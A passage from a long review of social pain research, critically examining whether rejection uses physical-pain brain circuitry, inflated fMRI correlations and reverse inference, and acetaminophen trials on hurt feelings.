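Woo and colleagues argue that the two patterns couldn't both reflect one general process, such as noticing that something is important. If the pain pattern measured importance, rejection could leave it unchanged only if rejection were much less important than heat. But then heat should have strongly activated the rejection pattern, and it didn't. This is a good argument against a single process fully explaining both patterns, though a minority of neurons could still respond to both heat and rejection, as some neurons in animals respond to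 two different rewards.

Later evidence suggests that the separation isn't complete. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* reports on brain activity in 165 people during bodily pain. This activity correlated slightly with a pattern for social rejection (0.017 on average) and about four times as strongly with a pattern for physical pain (0.074).

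The "rejection" pattern may also not be specific to rejection. When participants described their thoughts while looking at photographs of their former partner, 40% of their negative emotion words concerned sadness, 23% anger and only 10% pain. The photographs and instructions also brought back different memories. The classifier may have learned to recognise unhappy memories of a former partner rather than rejection itself.

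### Work since the pattern studies

Meyer, Williams and Eisenberger (2015), in *Why Social Pain Can Live on*, compared memories of social pain with memories of physical pain. Reliving social pain hurt more and produced more activity in the dACC and anterior insula, while reliving physical pain produced more activity in sensory pain regions. This supports the older idea that social pain is mainly affective, and fits poorly with the sensory overlap that Kross and colleagues reported. But because the social memories hurt more, the difference in the dACC may reflect how upset people were rather than the type of pain they remembered.

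The correlation between distress and dACC activity did not appear in a more recent experiment. In *The heart of social pain*, Dembling, Abaya and colleagues (2025) scanned 43 people playing Cyberball, mainly to see whether blood pressure affects social pain. Participants also did a shape-matching task that required similar decisions and button presses. Neither dACC nor insula activity was related to how hurt people said they felt, whether the researchers compared exclusion with inclusion or with shape-matching.

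Dembling and colleagues' results, from 43 people, are hard to reconcile with any correlation much above 0.4, let alone the 0.88 reported in 2003. The comparison isn't exact, because they averaged activity across each region, whereas the 2003 figure came from the part of the dACC where the correlation was strongest. Averaging could hide a small area whose activity tracks distress. But if so, activity in the dACC as a whole would be a misleading measure of hurt.

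Other researchers now apply pattern analysis to social pain more widely. Zhang, Qing and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts*, used it to study empathy in people who watched others experience exclusion or separation. But empathy for someone else's rejection may work differently from the pain of being rejected.

### What is left of the hypothesis

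There is now little support for the claim that being left out of a game hurts because it activates the dACC's pain circuitry. More intense rejection does seem to activate some of the same regions as physical pain, but mostly in different patterns.

A weaker version of the social pain idea is still plausible. Eisenberger herself writes that physical and social pain are not the same, but that they share distress and the motivation to end it. Woo and colleagues accept that the two may also share chemical systems, such as the brain's own opioids, but suggest that these may regulate unpleasant experiences in general. On this view, rejection and injury would produce separate signals that some of the same systems can calm. That could explain why holding a loved one's hand reduces physical pain, even if rejection and physical pain use different neurons.

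Someone designing a machine that dislikes rejection would therefore have little reason to route rejection through its signal for physical damage. The machine could have a separate trigger and penalty for rejection, and then reducing the damage signal would not automatically make it indifferent to other people.

The argument that social pain borrows the circuitry of physical pain also seemed to show that the pain of rejection is innate, since physical pain is. Without the shared circuitry, the case for innateness relies more on the observation that young animals cry when they lose their mothers. Those cries are good evidence for an innate response to separation from a carer, but not to being left out by strangers.

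## Inflated correlations and reverse inference in social brain imaging

The correlation of 0.88 between distress and dACC activity in the 2003 Cyberball study was high, but other studies of the time reported similar figures. Sander and colleagues found in 2005 that people's proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with the response of one small brain region to angry speech. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) argued in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* that a common mistake in analysis had produced most of these figures. The article first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience".

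Even when a brain response is real, researchers can misinterpret it. Much of the case that rejection is painful and approval is rewarding depends on reverse inference, in which researchers infer what people felt from activity in a brain region.

### The ceiling on a correlation

Vul and colleagues began with a puzzle. Every measurement contains some noise, and noise weakens correlations. The reliability of a measure, from 0 to 1, is how closely two measurements of the same people agree. On average,

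observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Vul and colleagues estimated that the reliability of personality and emotion questionnaires is rarely above 0.8, and that of activity in a voxel rarely above 0.7. The evidence on scans varied a lot. For example, when people tapped their fingers in repeated sessions, the reliability of the brain response ranged from 0 to 0.76.

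If a trait and a brain response were perfectly related, researchers should therefore observe a correlation of about √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.75. A perfect relationship is very unlikely, because other regions presumably affect the trait too. With a true correlation of 0.5, researchers should observe about 0.37.

This ceiling applies to the average result, and a small study can exceed it by luck. If the expected correlation is 0.75, a study of 13 people will find a correlation between about 0.34 and 0.92 in 95% of cases. Vul and colleagues called correlations above the ceiling "impossibly high", which is too strong for any single study. But luck should also have produced plenty of low correlations, so it doesn't explain why so many published ones were above the ceiling.

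### Choosing voxels by their correlation

The explanation Vul and colleagues proposed is that many researchers had analysed their data like this:

1. For each of thousands of voxels, they correlated people's brain activity with their questionnaire scores.
2. They kept the voxels where the correlation passed a statistical threshold.
3. They reported the correlation in those voxels, using the same data.

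Vul and colleagues call this a non-independent analysis. Noise raises the correlation in some voxels and lowers it in others, and the second step mostly keeps the voxels where noise raised it. The correlation reported in the third step is therefore too high, even if a real but weaker relationship exists.

To show how much this can inflate correlations, they simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels in which every number was random. About 100 voxels in such an experiment will pass a threshold of p < 0.01 by chance. With so few people, a voxel needs a correlation of about 0.72 to pass, and the average among those that do is about 0.78. Averaging the activity of these 100 voxels raises the correlation almost to 1, because their remaining noise cancels out while their chance resemblance to the questionnaire scores does not. In a real brain, neighbouring voxels share much of their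 noise, so averaging would raise the correlation less.

A graph of the result would show the points falling neatly along a line, but that would not be evidence of a real relationship. Vul and colleagues illustrated this by searching 3,315 stocks over 10 days of trading and finding a set whose prices correlated at −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

Selecting brain regions by their correlations can also create false differences between groups. Takahashi and colleagues reported in 2006 that jealousy about emotional infidelity correlated with insula activity in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03). But they had chosen that part of the insula because of its correlation in men. The pattern was reversed in another region, which they had chosen because of its correlation in women. Random data could have produced both results.

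### The survey and the replies

Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles that reported 274 significant correlations between brain activity and traits or feelings, and emailed the researchers to ask how they had calculated them. They received replies about 53 of the articles, 28 of which had used a non-independent analysis. Most of the correlations above the ceiling came from those 28 articles. The correlations from independent analyses clustered around 0.6, but that figure is probably too high as well, because much weaker correlations would often not have been significant in such small samples and might not have been published.

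Matthew Lieberman, who had co-written the 2003 study, replied with Berkman and Wager in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that searching the whole brain for correlated voxels is a valid single-step test. On their account, researchers who then plot the correlation are describing what they found, not testing it a second time. They also objected that the survey covered only how researchers had plotted their data, so it couldn't show that anyone had used an invalid test.

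Others also thought that Vul and colleagues had gone too far. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, wrote that Vul and colleagues' article wrongly cast suspicion on standard statistical methods. According to slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, selection does bias the correlations upwards, but a bias of unknown size doesn't make a result meaningless.

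The critics are right that a search of the whole brain can show that a correlation exists. But the same search can't give a fair estimate of its strength, and most readers would take 0.88 as an estimate. The strength matters because a correlation of 0.88 would account for 77% of the differences in distress between people, while a correlation of 0.2 would account for 4%.

The defence also holds only if the original search used a strict enough threshold. In the 2003 study, a result had to reach p < 0.005 in at least 10 adjacent voxels, and the researchers estimated the chance of a false positive at less than one in a million per voxel. When Vul and colleagues simulated pure noise with these settings, a cluster of that size appeared in nearly every run. It still appeared in 60% of runs when they assumed that the brain filled only a tenth of the image. A threshold of 27 to 41 adjacent voxels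 would have been appropriate.

This second error seems to have been much rarer than non-independent analysis. Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back* reported that only two papers were known to contain it. The error also doesn't prove that the 2003 result was a fluke, because the activity appeared roughly where the researchers had predicted, and noise could have produced a cluster anywhere. But the published statistics gave far less protection against a fluke than they seemed to.

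### Why small samples produce big correlations

A significance threshold limits which correlations researchers can report. The table shows the lowest correlation that passes p < 0.005 in a one-sided test, and the range in which 95% of results should fall if the true correlation is 0.2.

| People in the study | Lowest correlation that passes | Range of results if the correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
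| 13 | 0.68 | −0.39 to 0.68 |
| 43 | 0.39 | −0.11 to 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.14 to 0.26 |

With 13 people, only a very high correlation can pass this threshold. If the true correlation is 0.2, researchers will usually find nothing, and any correlation they do find will be more than three times the true value. Dembling and colleagues scanned 43 people, which was still too few to rule out a correlation of 0.2 between distress and dACC activity.

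Later studies with better safeguards show how fragile such findings can be. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* (2024) searched half of its brain scans for links between political views and the size of brain regions. The researchers preregistered what they found, publicly recording their predictions and planned analyses before they looked at the other half. Social ideology was related to the volume of the anterior cingulate in the first half of the scans but not in the second. Without the second half, this correlation could easily have been published as a finding. The study measured the size of regions rather than their activity, but selecting correlations from a search has the same effect with either measure.

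*The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits across regions, networks, signatures* (2025) reports an attempt to predict people's tendency towards negative emotions from their brain activity, with a separate group held back for testing. No single voxel's contribution survived correction for the number of tests. Removing any one region or network from the model lowered its predictive correlation by at most 0.03. If the relevant information is that widely distributed, a single patch of the cingulate is unlikely to predict such a trait well. Distress after a particular game might be more localised than a lasting trait, but showing this would require a large sample.

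### From brain activity back to feelings

A brain scan can show that people who feel pain have activity in the dACC. It doesn't follow that people with activity in the dACC feel pain, just as clouds in the sky don't always mean rain. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used Bayes' rule to work out how much such an inference is worth:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

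The left side is the probability that a mental process took place, given that the region was active. It depends on how often the process activates the region, on how likely the process was before anyone looked at the scan, and on how often the region is active overall. The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how often the region is active when the process occurs, divided by how often it is active when the process doesn't occur. By convention, a factor between 1 and 3 counts as weak evidence, 3 to 10 as moderate, and more than 10 as strong.

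Poldrack tested this on Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. In a database of published results, the area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that didn't (8.5%), which gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. A researcher who thought it equally likely that a task did or did not involve language would become 69% confident that it did after seeing activity there. But most comparisons in the database didn't involve language, and of the 365 with activity in Broca's area, only 45% did.

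Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Statements that "the dACC" or "the striatum" was active therefore warrant caution, since both are large.

Regions that respond to many tasks are the least informative. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, discusses a newspaper article claiming that insula activity showed people loved their iPhones. Poldrack had pointed out that the front of the insula was active in nearly a third of all imaging studies. On the generous assumption that love activates it in two thirds of studies, the Bayes factor is 2, so someone who started with a 5% belief that people love their phones should raise it to about 10%.

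### Is the dACC selective for pain?

Negative emotion, pain and cognitive control all activate an overlapping part of the dACC, as Shackman, Salomons and colleagues (2011) reported in *The Integration of Negative Affect, Pain, and Cognitive Control in the Cingulate Cortex*. By Poldrack's reasoning, dACC activity during rejection should therefore be weak evidence of pain.

Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) disagreed in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*. They accepted that many processes activate the region, but argued that this doesn't settle what its activity indicates. To find out, they used Neurosynth, an automated database that links the locations of brain activity reported in 10,903 studies to the words used in the articles.

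They chose eight points along the dACC and compared four terms. Activity was significantly associated with "pain" at seven of the points, with "conflict" at one, and with "executive" and "salience" at none. They concluded that pain was the best interpretation of dACC activity. If they were right, the region's response to rejection would be better evidence that rejection hurts than critics had supposed.

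Within days, Yarkoni, who had created Neurosynth, published a detailed rebuttal titled *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). He objected that Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared z-scores, which measure the strength of the evidence for a link rather than the strength of the link. A common term can have a high z-score even if its link with a region is weak, because there are so many studies of it.

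This can't explain why pain did better than executive function, which had more studies (531, compared with 410 for pain). But it could hide links with rarer terms. When Yarkoni ranked the terms at one point in the dACC by estimated probability, the top three were "experiencing" (86%), "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%). At another point, a term for a task in which people try to win money scored 84%, and "nociceptive", a technical word for pain signals, scored 83%. Yarkoni acknowledged that estimates for rare terms are unreliable, but he argued that this was a reason to withhold judgement rather than conclude that pain had the strongest link.

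According to Yarkoni's *Still not selective*, Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they only wanted to know whether the evidence supported an inference to pain, not how probable pain was. Yarkoni answered that a high z-score only makes it more certain that the link between a region and pain isn't zero. Yarkoni's argument is better, because calling a region selective for pain means that its link with pain is much stronger than its other links.

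The comparison may also be biased towards pain because pain is easy to produce in a scanner. A hot plate on the arm reliably hurts, whereas a photograph meant to cause fear or disgust usually has a mild effect. Even if the dACC played the same part in pain and fear, researchers would find activity there more often in studies of pain.

Yarkoni's most awkward objection to the theory of social pain is that the peak reported in the 2003 study lies in the supplementary motor area, just above the dACC, where Neurosynth shows no significant association with pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger had complained that researchers often confuse the two regions. Yarkoni admitted to having made this mistake, but pointed out that the 2003 study contains it too. So even if the dACC were selective for pain, the original result would not be evidence that exclusion hurts.

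### How both sides can be nearly right about the numbers

Tor Wager had helped Lieberman defend the field in 2009, but in *Pain in the ACC?* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2016) he joined Yarkoni, Poldrack and seven others in opposing Lieberman. Wager and colleagues from his laboratory took one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found to be selective for pain, and read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity nearby. Only 12% of the studies were about pain. Half were about cognition, including attention (19%) and memory (12%), according to *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018).

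The 12% figure depends partly on how common pain studies are, so it is not a refutation by itself. In the version of Neurosynth that Lieberman and Eisenberger used, "pain" was a term for only 410 of the 10,903 studies, or about 3.8%. Activity at this point therefore raises the odds that a study is about pain by a factor of roughly 3.5. This estimate is rough because the 3.8% comes from the words in the studies and the 12% from reading them.

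The much higher probability of 82% comes from a Neurosynth calculation that treats every term as if it applied to half of all studies. Getting from 50% to 82% takes a Bayes factor of 4.6, which would raise a starting probability of 3.8% to only 15%. That is close to what Wager and colleagues found at a nearby point, so the two sides' figures are fairly consistent. Activity in parts of the dACC is moderate evidence of pain, but most studies that find it are about something else.

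Neither starting point is right for Cyberball, because researchers know before looking at the scan that excluded players usually report distress and that exclusion also surprises them. The Bayes factor above compares pain with the average of all other scanner tasks, but surprise or conflict may activate the dACC more often than average. Suppose the region is active in 40% of pain studies, 30% of conflict studies and 10% of studies overall. Its activity would then favour pain over an average task by about 4 to 1, but over conflict by only 1.3 to 1.

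Wager and colleagues also object to looking for one word to describe a region with about 550 million neurons, of which only a small minority respond to pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger themselves suggested that the dACC might respond to any threat to survival, including hunger and breathlessness. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a region that responded to all of these threats would not be selective for pain.

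Activity across the whole brain should be better evidence than activity in one region. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng compared their combined map of Cyberball studies with the maps for 1,335 terms in Neurosynth. The best matches included "social", "autobiographical", "mental states" and "theory of mind" (reasoning about other people's thoughts). The match doesn't show whether players were thinking about their exclusion or merely had less to do.

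### What activity in the striatum adds

Two of Poldrack's examples of reverse inference concern the striatum. In one study, the striatum was active when people punished someone who had cheated them, and the researchers concluded that punishing was rewarding. In another, the striatum of mother rats responded more to suckling pups than to cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

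The same rule shows how much a response in the ventral striatum strengthens the case that approval is rewarding. Suppose, for illustration, that the region is active in 40% of comparisons that involve reward and 5% of those that don't, which gives a Bayes factor of 8. Someone who was already 90% sure that people enjoy compliments would become about 99% sure. The scan would matter more for a doubtful claim. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that people enjoy punishing cheats, the same activity would raise it to 67%.

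The Bayes factor also depends on which explanations are compared. The ventral striatum responds to pleasant surprises, so its response to unexpected praise hardly distinguishes a liking for approval from a liking for good news in general. The Bayes factor is about 1 for whether approval is an innate or a learned reward, because the region responds to both.

### Remedies, and the findings that pass

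Researchers can avoid non-independent analysis fairly easily. They can choose a region based on anatomy or an earlier study before they look at the correlation, or use half of each person's scans to choose voxels and the other half to measure the correlation. Vul and colleagues point out that splitting the scans makes each person's measurement noisier but doesn't reduce the number of people.

Preregistration prevents a subtler kind of selection, in which researchers try several regions or thresholds and report the one that worked. Larger samples reduce how much any significance threshold inflates the correlations that pass it. Pattern decoding helps with reverse inference, because a pattern of activity can be much more specific to an experience than a region's average activity. It only helps if researchers test the pattern on new data and on several other experiences that might produce it.

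The main findings on approval and rejection meet these standards to different degrees:

| Finding | Safeguard | People | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ventral striatum follows social prediction errors | Location fixed in advance from an earlier study | 61 | It may follow approval itself |
| The ventral striatum responds to expected social reward | Many studies pooled | 696 | People were also preparing to press a button |
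| Praise and money produce similar patterns in the striatum | Patterns tested on the other reward | 19 | Overall activity may explain the decoding |
| Rejection and painful heat produce different patterns | Patterns tested on people left out of training | 60 | The patterns may not be specific to rejection |
| Exclusion does not reliably activate the dACC | Many studies pooled | 1,817 | A small effect could be missed |

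The ventral striatum's response to social reward has the best support, since it appeared both in pooled studies and at a location researchers had chosen in advance. Pooled results can still be biased if researchers are more likely to report activity where they expect it. This makes the absence of a dACC response more convincing, because many researchers who ran Cyberball imaging studies had a well-known reason to look for one.

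Detecting a correlation across people requires a much larger sample than detecting an average response. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between responses to praise and responses to neutral remarks, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a study needs about 34 people. To detect a correlation of 0.2 between people's responses to praise and their use of social media, it needs about 194, even if the researchers test only one brain region. The evidence that approval activates the striatum is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this activity explains why some people want approval more than others.

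## Acetaminophen and hurt feelings

Rejection and physical pain produce some of the same brain activity, but scans can't show whether that activity makes rejection hurt. Researchers can test this safely with a painkiller, because it interferes with the supposed shared mechanism. If the same system makes both burns and rejection unpleasant, a drug that dampens it should make both easier to bear.

In *Acetaminophen Reduces Social Pain*, DeWall, MacDonald and colleagues (2010) were the first to test whether acetaminophen eases hurt feelings. Acetaminophen (paracetamol), the painkiller in Tylenol, suits this test because it works mainly in the central nervous system rather than at the site of an injury, although nobody knows exactly how.

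Even if acetaminophen clearly reduced hurt feelings, it might do so other than by acting on pain, for instance by making people less emotional in general. Participants might also guess that they had taken a painkiller and feel better for that reason. A null result would be ambiguous too, because the drug might act on a stage of pain processing that rejection doesn't involve.

### Three weeks of pills

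In the first experiment, 62 healthy students took one pill on waking and another an hour before sleep for three weeks. Thirty took pills containing 500 mg of acetaminophen each, and the other 32 took a placebo. Every evening the students filled in a questionnaire about how much that day's events, such as being teased, had hurt their feelings. The experiment therefore measured hurt from everyday events rather than from a rejection the researchers controlled.

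Hurt feelings fell significantly in the acetaminophen group, by 0.0081 points a day (p < 0.05). The placebo group's increase of 0.0035 points a day was not significant. Over the 20 days between the first and last reports, the acetaminophen group's decline totals about 0.16 points, on a scale where the group averages were between 2 and 3.

But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other doesn't show that the groups changed differently. Showing that requires a test of the difference between the slopes, which was 0.012 points a day and only marginally significant (p ≈ 0.10). The prediction that hurt would fall over time on the drug but not on placebo therefore has weak support.

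On the last day, the acetaminophen group scored 0.38 points lower, or about three quarters of a standard deviation (p < 0.005). However, that group had already scored 0.14 points lower on the first day. This first-day gap could be an early effect of the drug or a chance difference between the groups. If it was chance, more than a third of the final gap was there from the start.

The gradual fall is also odd for a drug that leaves the body so quickly. DeWall and colleagues put its half-life at about four hours, so only an eighth of a pill taken at 8 a.m. would remain at 8 p.m., and the bedtime pill would mostly work while people slept. They acknowledge that the drug was unlikely to build up, but suggest that people who felt less hurt at the time also found it easier to think about a rejection more positively, which could add up over weeks.

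### Less brain activity, similar distress

The second experiment doubled the daily dose to 2,000 mg. After three weeks on acetaminophen (10 people) or placebo (15), participants played Cyberball in a scanner, where they were first included and then excluded. The difference in activity between exclusion and inclusion was smaller on the drug, by 0.89 standard deviations in the dACC and 0.96 in the anterior insula. It was also smaller in the posterior insula and the right amygdala, and no region showed a larger difference on the drug.

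The drug did not significantly change how distressed people said they felt. DeWall and colleagues describe the two groups' distress as equal, but their test statistic implies a gap of about half a standard deviation, and they don't say which group reported more distress. Because the sample was so small, the margin of error is more than 0.8 standard deviations either way, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

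The scans can't show that the drug made exclusion hurt less. That conclusion would require inferring a feeling from brain activity, a reverse inference, which is weak when the participants' own reports don't support it. A scanner measures blood oxygen, so a drug that weakened the response of blood vessels would shrink the measured difference between exclusion and inclusion without changing any feeling. The researchers list as a limitation that they didn't test the same people's response to physical pain.

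MacDonald and DeWall registered a trial, *Effects of Acetaminophen on Hurt Feelings* (2007), at the University of Toronto with 60 students and a dose of 2,000 mg a day. Syfrah, a website that copies trial records, lists daily hurt feelings over 21 days as the main outcome, with other emotions and self-worth as secondary outcomes. The published diary experiment had 62 students and half the registered dose, and the article gives no results for self-worth. If this was the registered trial, the dose changed and an outcome that matters to sociometer theory is missing. Otherwise, the registered trial's results may never have been published.

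### The later trials

George Slavich and colleagues ran a similar diary trial, and Neuroscience News' *Acetaminophen and forgiveness may alleviate emotional and physical pain of exclusion* reproduces its 2019 abstract. They assigned 42 young adults to 1,000 mg of acetaminophen a day, a placebo or no pill, and recorded their forgiveness and everyday hurt feelings for 20 days. Acetaminophen reduced hurt feelings by 18.5%, but only in people who were very forgiving.

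Slavich and colleagues had predicted that acetaminophen would work best after days of high forgiveness, so they weren't just searching for a subgroup in which it worked. But they measured forgiveness rather than assigning it. Forgiving people may have milder quarrels or kinder friends, and people who are less hurt presumably find it easier to forgive. The trial is therefore weak evidence that taking the drug and deciding to forgive would help more than doing either alone.

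Hofman, Wieser and van der Veen (2021) tested rejection directly in *Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses to social rejection*. In Rotterdam, 72 students took acetaminophen or a placebo, predicted whether strangers had accepted them, and then saw the strangers' answers. The heart slows briefly after bad news, and the students' hearts slowed most after unexpected rejection. Acetaminophen did not change this slowing or the P3, an electrical brain response that occurs about a third of a second after an event.

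Acetaminophen did seem to change people's predictions. People on placebo predicted acceptance less often as the rejections accumulated, while those on acetaminophen stayed as optimistic as they began. Hofman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that rejection hurt less, so people learned less from it. But people can fail to learn from rejection for other reasons, such as paying less attention. Will and colleagues' 2020 study of people with low self-esteem also suggests that people who learn slowly aren't necessarily less hurt.

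An entry in the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met Mensen that appears to describe this study lists the slowing of the heart as the primary outcome and predictions as a secondary one. The researchers found no effect on the slowing of the heart, and they called the effect they found on predictions "unexpected."

The largest test with Cyberball is Kozel's doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Social Pain* (2016). Kozel wanted to know why the drug hadn't changed reported distress in the scanner experiment. Among 125 participants, exclusion strongly lowered need satisfaction, but acetaminophen made no significant difference overall. It reduced the effect of exclusion only in people who normally took the drug less than once a month.

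Regular users might have become less sensitive to acetaminophen, but this subgroup result was exploratory. Kozel also considered self-esteem, sensitivity to rejection, people's reasons for taking the drug and their usual dose. Testing five such characteristics gives about a 23% chance of at least one false positive if there are no real effects and the tests are independent (1 − 0.95⁵). The questionnaire may also have hidden a real effect, because some items asked who got the ball, which a painkiller can't change.

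Results for other painkillers are also mixed. Vangelisti and colleagues (2014) gave people 400 mg of ibuprofen or a placebo, then had them play Cyberball and write about a betrayal. Women on ibuprofen reported less hurt than women on placebo, but men reported more. The researchers suggest that men usually suppress emotional pain and that the drug disrupted this. That is possible, but the reversal doesn't follow from the theory of shared pain.

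In a trial of 71 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, duloxetine and pregabalin reduced physical pain but not the pain of having others dismiss the illness. This doesn't clearly show that the two kinds of pain are separate, because the questionnaire about dismissal concerned how other people treat the patient, which the patient's medicine can do little to change.

### Do the studies agree?

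Brooks, Cordero and colleagues (2025), in *Social pain*, reviewed 14 randomised trials of treatments for social pain, including the fibromyalgia trial. They write that all the acetaminophen studies "agreed" that the drug reduced social pain compared with placebo. They mean three trials, and none of the three fits that description well:

- For DeWall and colleagues, the review gives the slope in each group but not the marginal test of the difference. It reports the reduced brain activity and leaves out the unchanged distress.
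- For Slavich and colleagues, the results section correctly says that the drug worked only in forgiving people. The discussion then says that acetaminophen alone reduced social pain.
- For Hofman and colleagues, the review describes the change in predictions and omits the null results for the heart and brain, although they are in the article's title. It also lists a depression questionnaire as the outcome measure, which neither the abstract nor the register entry mentions.

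Each trial found a result in the expected direction, so the review's claim has some support. But the trials found these results on different outcomes, and if any favourable outcome counts as agreement, trials will rarely seem to disagree. If a trial tests four independent outcomes at the 5% significance level and the drug does nothing, there is still a 19% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁴), and about half of those results would favour the drug.

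Samples this small make selective reporting more harmful. The table shows roughly how likely each experiment was to detect an effect of half a standard deviation in a simple comparison of drug and placebo. It includes *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing* (Garrison, McDonald and colleagues, 2021), which wasn't a study of rejection.

| Experiment | People on drug and placebo | What it measured | Chance of detecting the effect |
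|---|---|---|---|
| DeWall and colleagues, diary | 30 and 32 | Everyday hurt feelings | 49% |
| DeWall and colleagues, scanner | 10 and 15 | Response to exclusion | 21% |
| Slavich and colleagues | 15 and 14 | Everyday hurt feelings | 25% |
| Hofman and colleagues | 33 and 36 | Response to strangers' verdicts | 53% |
| Kozel, excluded players | About 31 each | Response to exclusion | 49% |
| Garrison and colleagues | About 72 each | Response to pictures and to right or wrong answers | 84% |

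None of the experiments on rejection had much more than a 50% chance of detecting a moderate effect, so their null results are weak evidence that acetaminophen does nothing, and their significant results probably overstate any effect it has.

A replication of the diary experiment would need about 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between slopes as large as the one in 2010, and more if the true difference is smaller. A brief search up to 2026 found no preregistered replication, though one may exist. The Rotterdam trial comes closest to a preregistered test, and its registered main outcome was null.

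Another reason to want a stricter test is that expecting relief can itself reduce hurt feelings. Koban and colleagues (2017) told 20 people who had recently gone through a break-up that a nasal spray was a strong painkiller that also relieved negative feelings, and told another 20 that it was plain saline. Negative feelings fell by about one standard deviation more in the first group. In *Effects of an open-label placebo intervention on reactions to social exclusion*, Stumpp, Jauch and colleagues (2023) gave some participants a placebo and told them it was one. According to Brooks and colleagues, excluded people who took the placebo reported less hurt than those who took nothing, by 0.77 standard deviations.

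Both effects are about as large as the gap in hurt feelings that DeWall and colleagues found on the last day of their diary experiment. If even some participants in a drug trial can tell what they have taken, their expectations could produce a modest benefit that could be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

### Does the drug dull feeling in general?

If acetaminophen does reduce hurt feelings, it might do so by weakening all emotional reactions, including pleasant ones. The drug would then reduce the hurt of rejection for the same reason that it reduces the pleasure of a holiday photograph, and the result would not be evidence of a system shared by rejection and physical pain.

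Durso, Luttrell and Way tested this in 2015 by showing people pleasant and unpleasant photographs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Acetaminophen May Reduce Both Pain and Pleasure*, people on the drug rated unpleasant pictures as less unpleasant, pleasant ones as less pleasant, and both as less moving. In the second experiment, 85 people also judged how much blue each picture contained. The drug didn't affect those judgements, so it wasn't simply making people give less extreme answers to any question.

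According to the pseudonymous blog Neurocritic (2015), the main evidence supported the hypothesis, but both experiments also produced "a raft of null results."

In 2016, Way, Mischkowski and Crocker also published two experiments on empathy, with 80 and 114 students. Students who had taken 1,000 mg of acetaminophen felt less distress when they read about other people's injuries and misfortunes. In the larger experiment, they also felt less concern for a stranger they watched being left out of Cyberball. The researchers took this as a sign that people use their own pain system to empathise with someone else's pain.

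In *A Social Analgesic?*, Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) later analysed a previously unpublished part of the larger experiment, in which the same 114 people read four happy stories, including one about a marriage proposal and one about a pay rise. People on acetaminophen took less pleasure in the stories, although they didn't judge the events to be significantly less positive.

Within this one group, acetaminophen reduced distress at other people's physical pain by about 0.59 standard deviations, distress at their social pain by 0.38, and pleasure at their good news by 0.67. If the drug worked on empathy through a pain system, its effect on pleasure should have been by far the smallest. It was the largest, though the differences between these figures could easily be due to chance.

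This group also guessed what they had taken slightly better than chance, with 62% answering correctly. Their guesses did not explain the loss of pleasure, but controlling for them weakened the evidence that the drug made the excluded player's pain seem milder, from p = 0.043 to p = 0.091.

Other findings count against general blunting. In the 2010 diary experiment, acetaminophen had no significant effect on daily positive emotion. *A Social Analgesic?* found no change in general mood. *Acetaminophen Potentiates Fear Processing* (2021), a trial with 94 people, found that the drug strengthened emotional reactions to threatening things such as snakes, spiders, handguns and needles, the opposite of what either theory predicts.

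Garrison and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 173 students. Emotional pictures and feedback in a learning task both produced the usual electrical responses in the brain, and 1,000 mg of acetaminophen didn't alter either response (143 people had usable data for each). The researchers lost too much data from a third task, on handling conflicting information, to judge the drug's effect on it. The study measured electrical responses rather than feelings, so it doesn't directly contradict the picture ratings, but it does make a strong general dampening of emotion less likely.

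General emotional blunting is therefore no better established than a specific effect on social pain, and much of the evidence that acetaminophen dulls pleasant feelings comes from Way's collaborations. But general blunting doesn't have to be proven to be a valid objection. The drug's effects support a shared system for physical and social pain only if it leaves other emotions alone, and no trial has shown that convincingly.

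Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by giving a large group the drug or a placebo and measuring four things in each person: pain from heat, hurt from rejection, pleasure from acceptance, and disgust at a picture. If physical pain and rejection share a system, the drug should reduce the pain and hurt much more than the pleasure and disgust. If the drug blunts feelings in general, all four should shrink. Kozel's exploratory results weakly support general blunting, since they suggested the drug might dull the pleasure of inclusion as well as the hurt of exclusion.

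The same ambiguity would arise in a machine. It could compute its penalties for damage and rejection separately, then multiply every reward and penalty by a single sensitivity setting. Turning the setting down would reduce both penalties, as a painkiller might in people, even though the machine had no shared system for pain.

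## Social reward in mice and voles

Acetaminophen reaches the whole brain, so even a clear effect on hurt feelings wouldn't show which cells were responsible. In mice, researchers can switch one type of cell on or off within a fraction of a second and watch what the animal does. They have used this method to trace circuits that make company rewarding and isolation unpleasant.

### How animal experiments test causes

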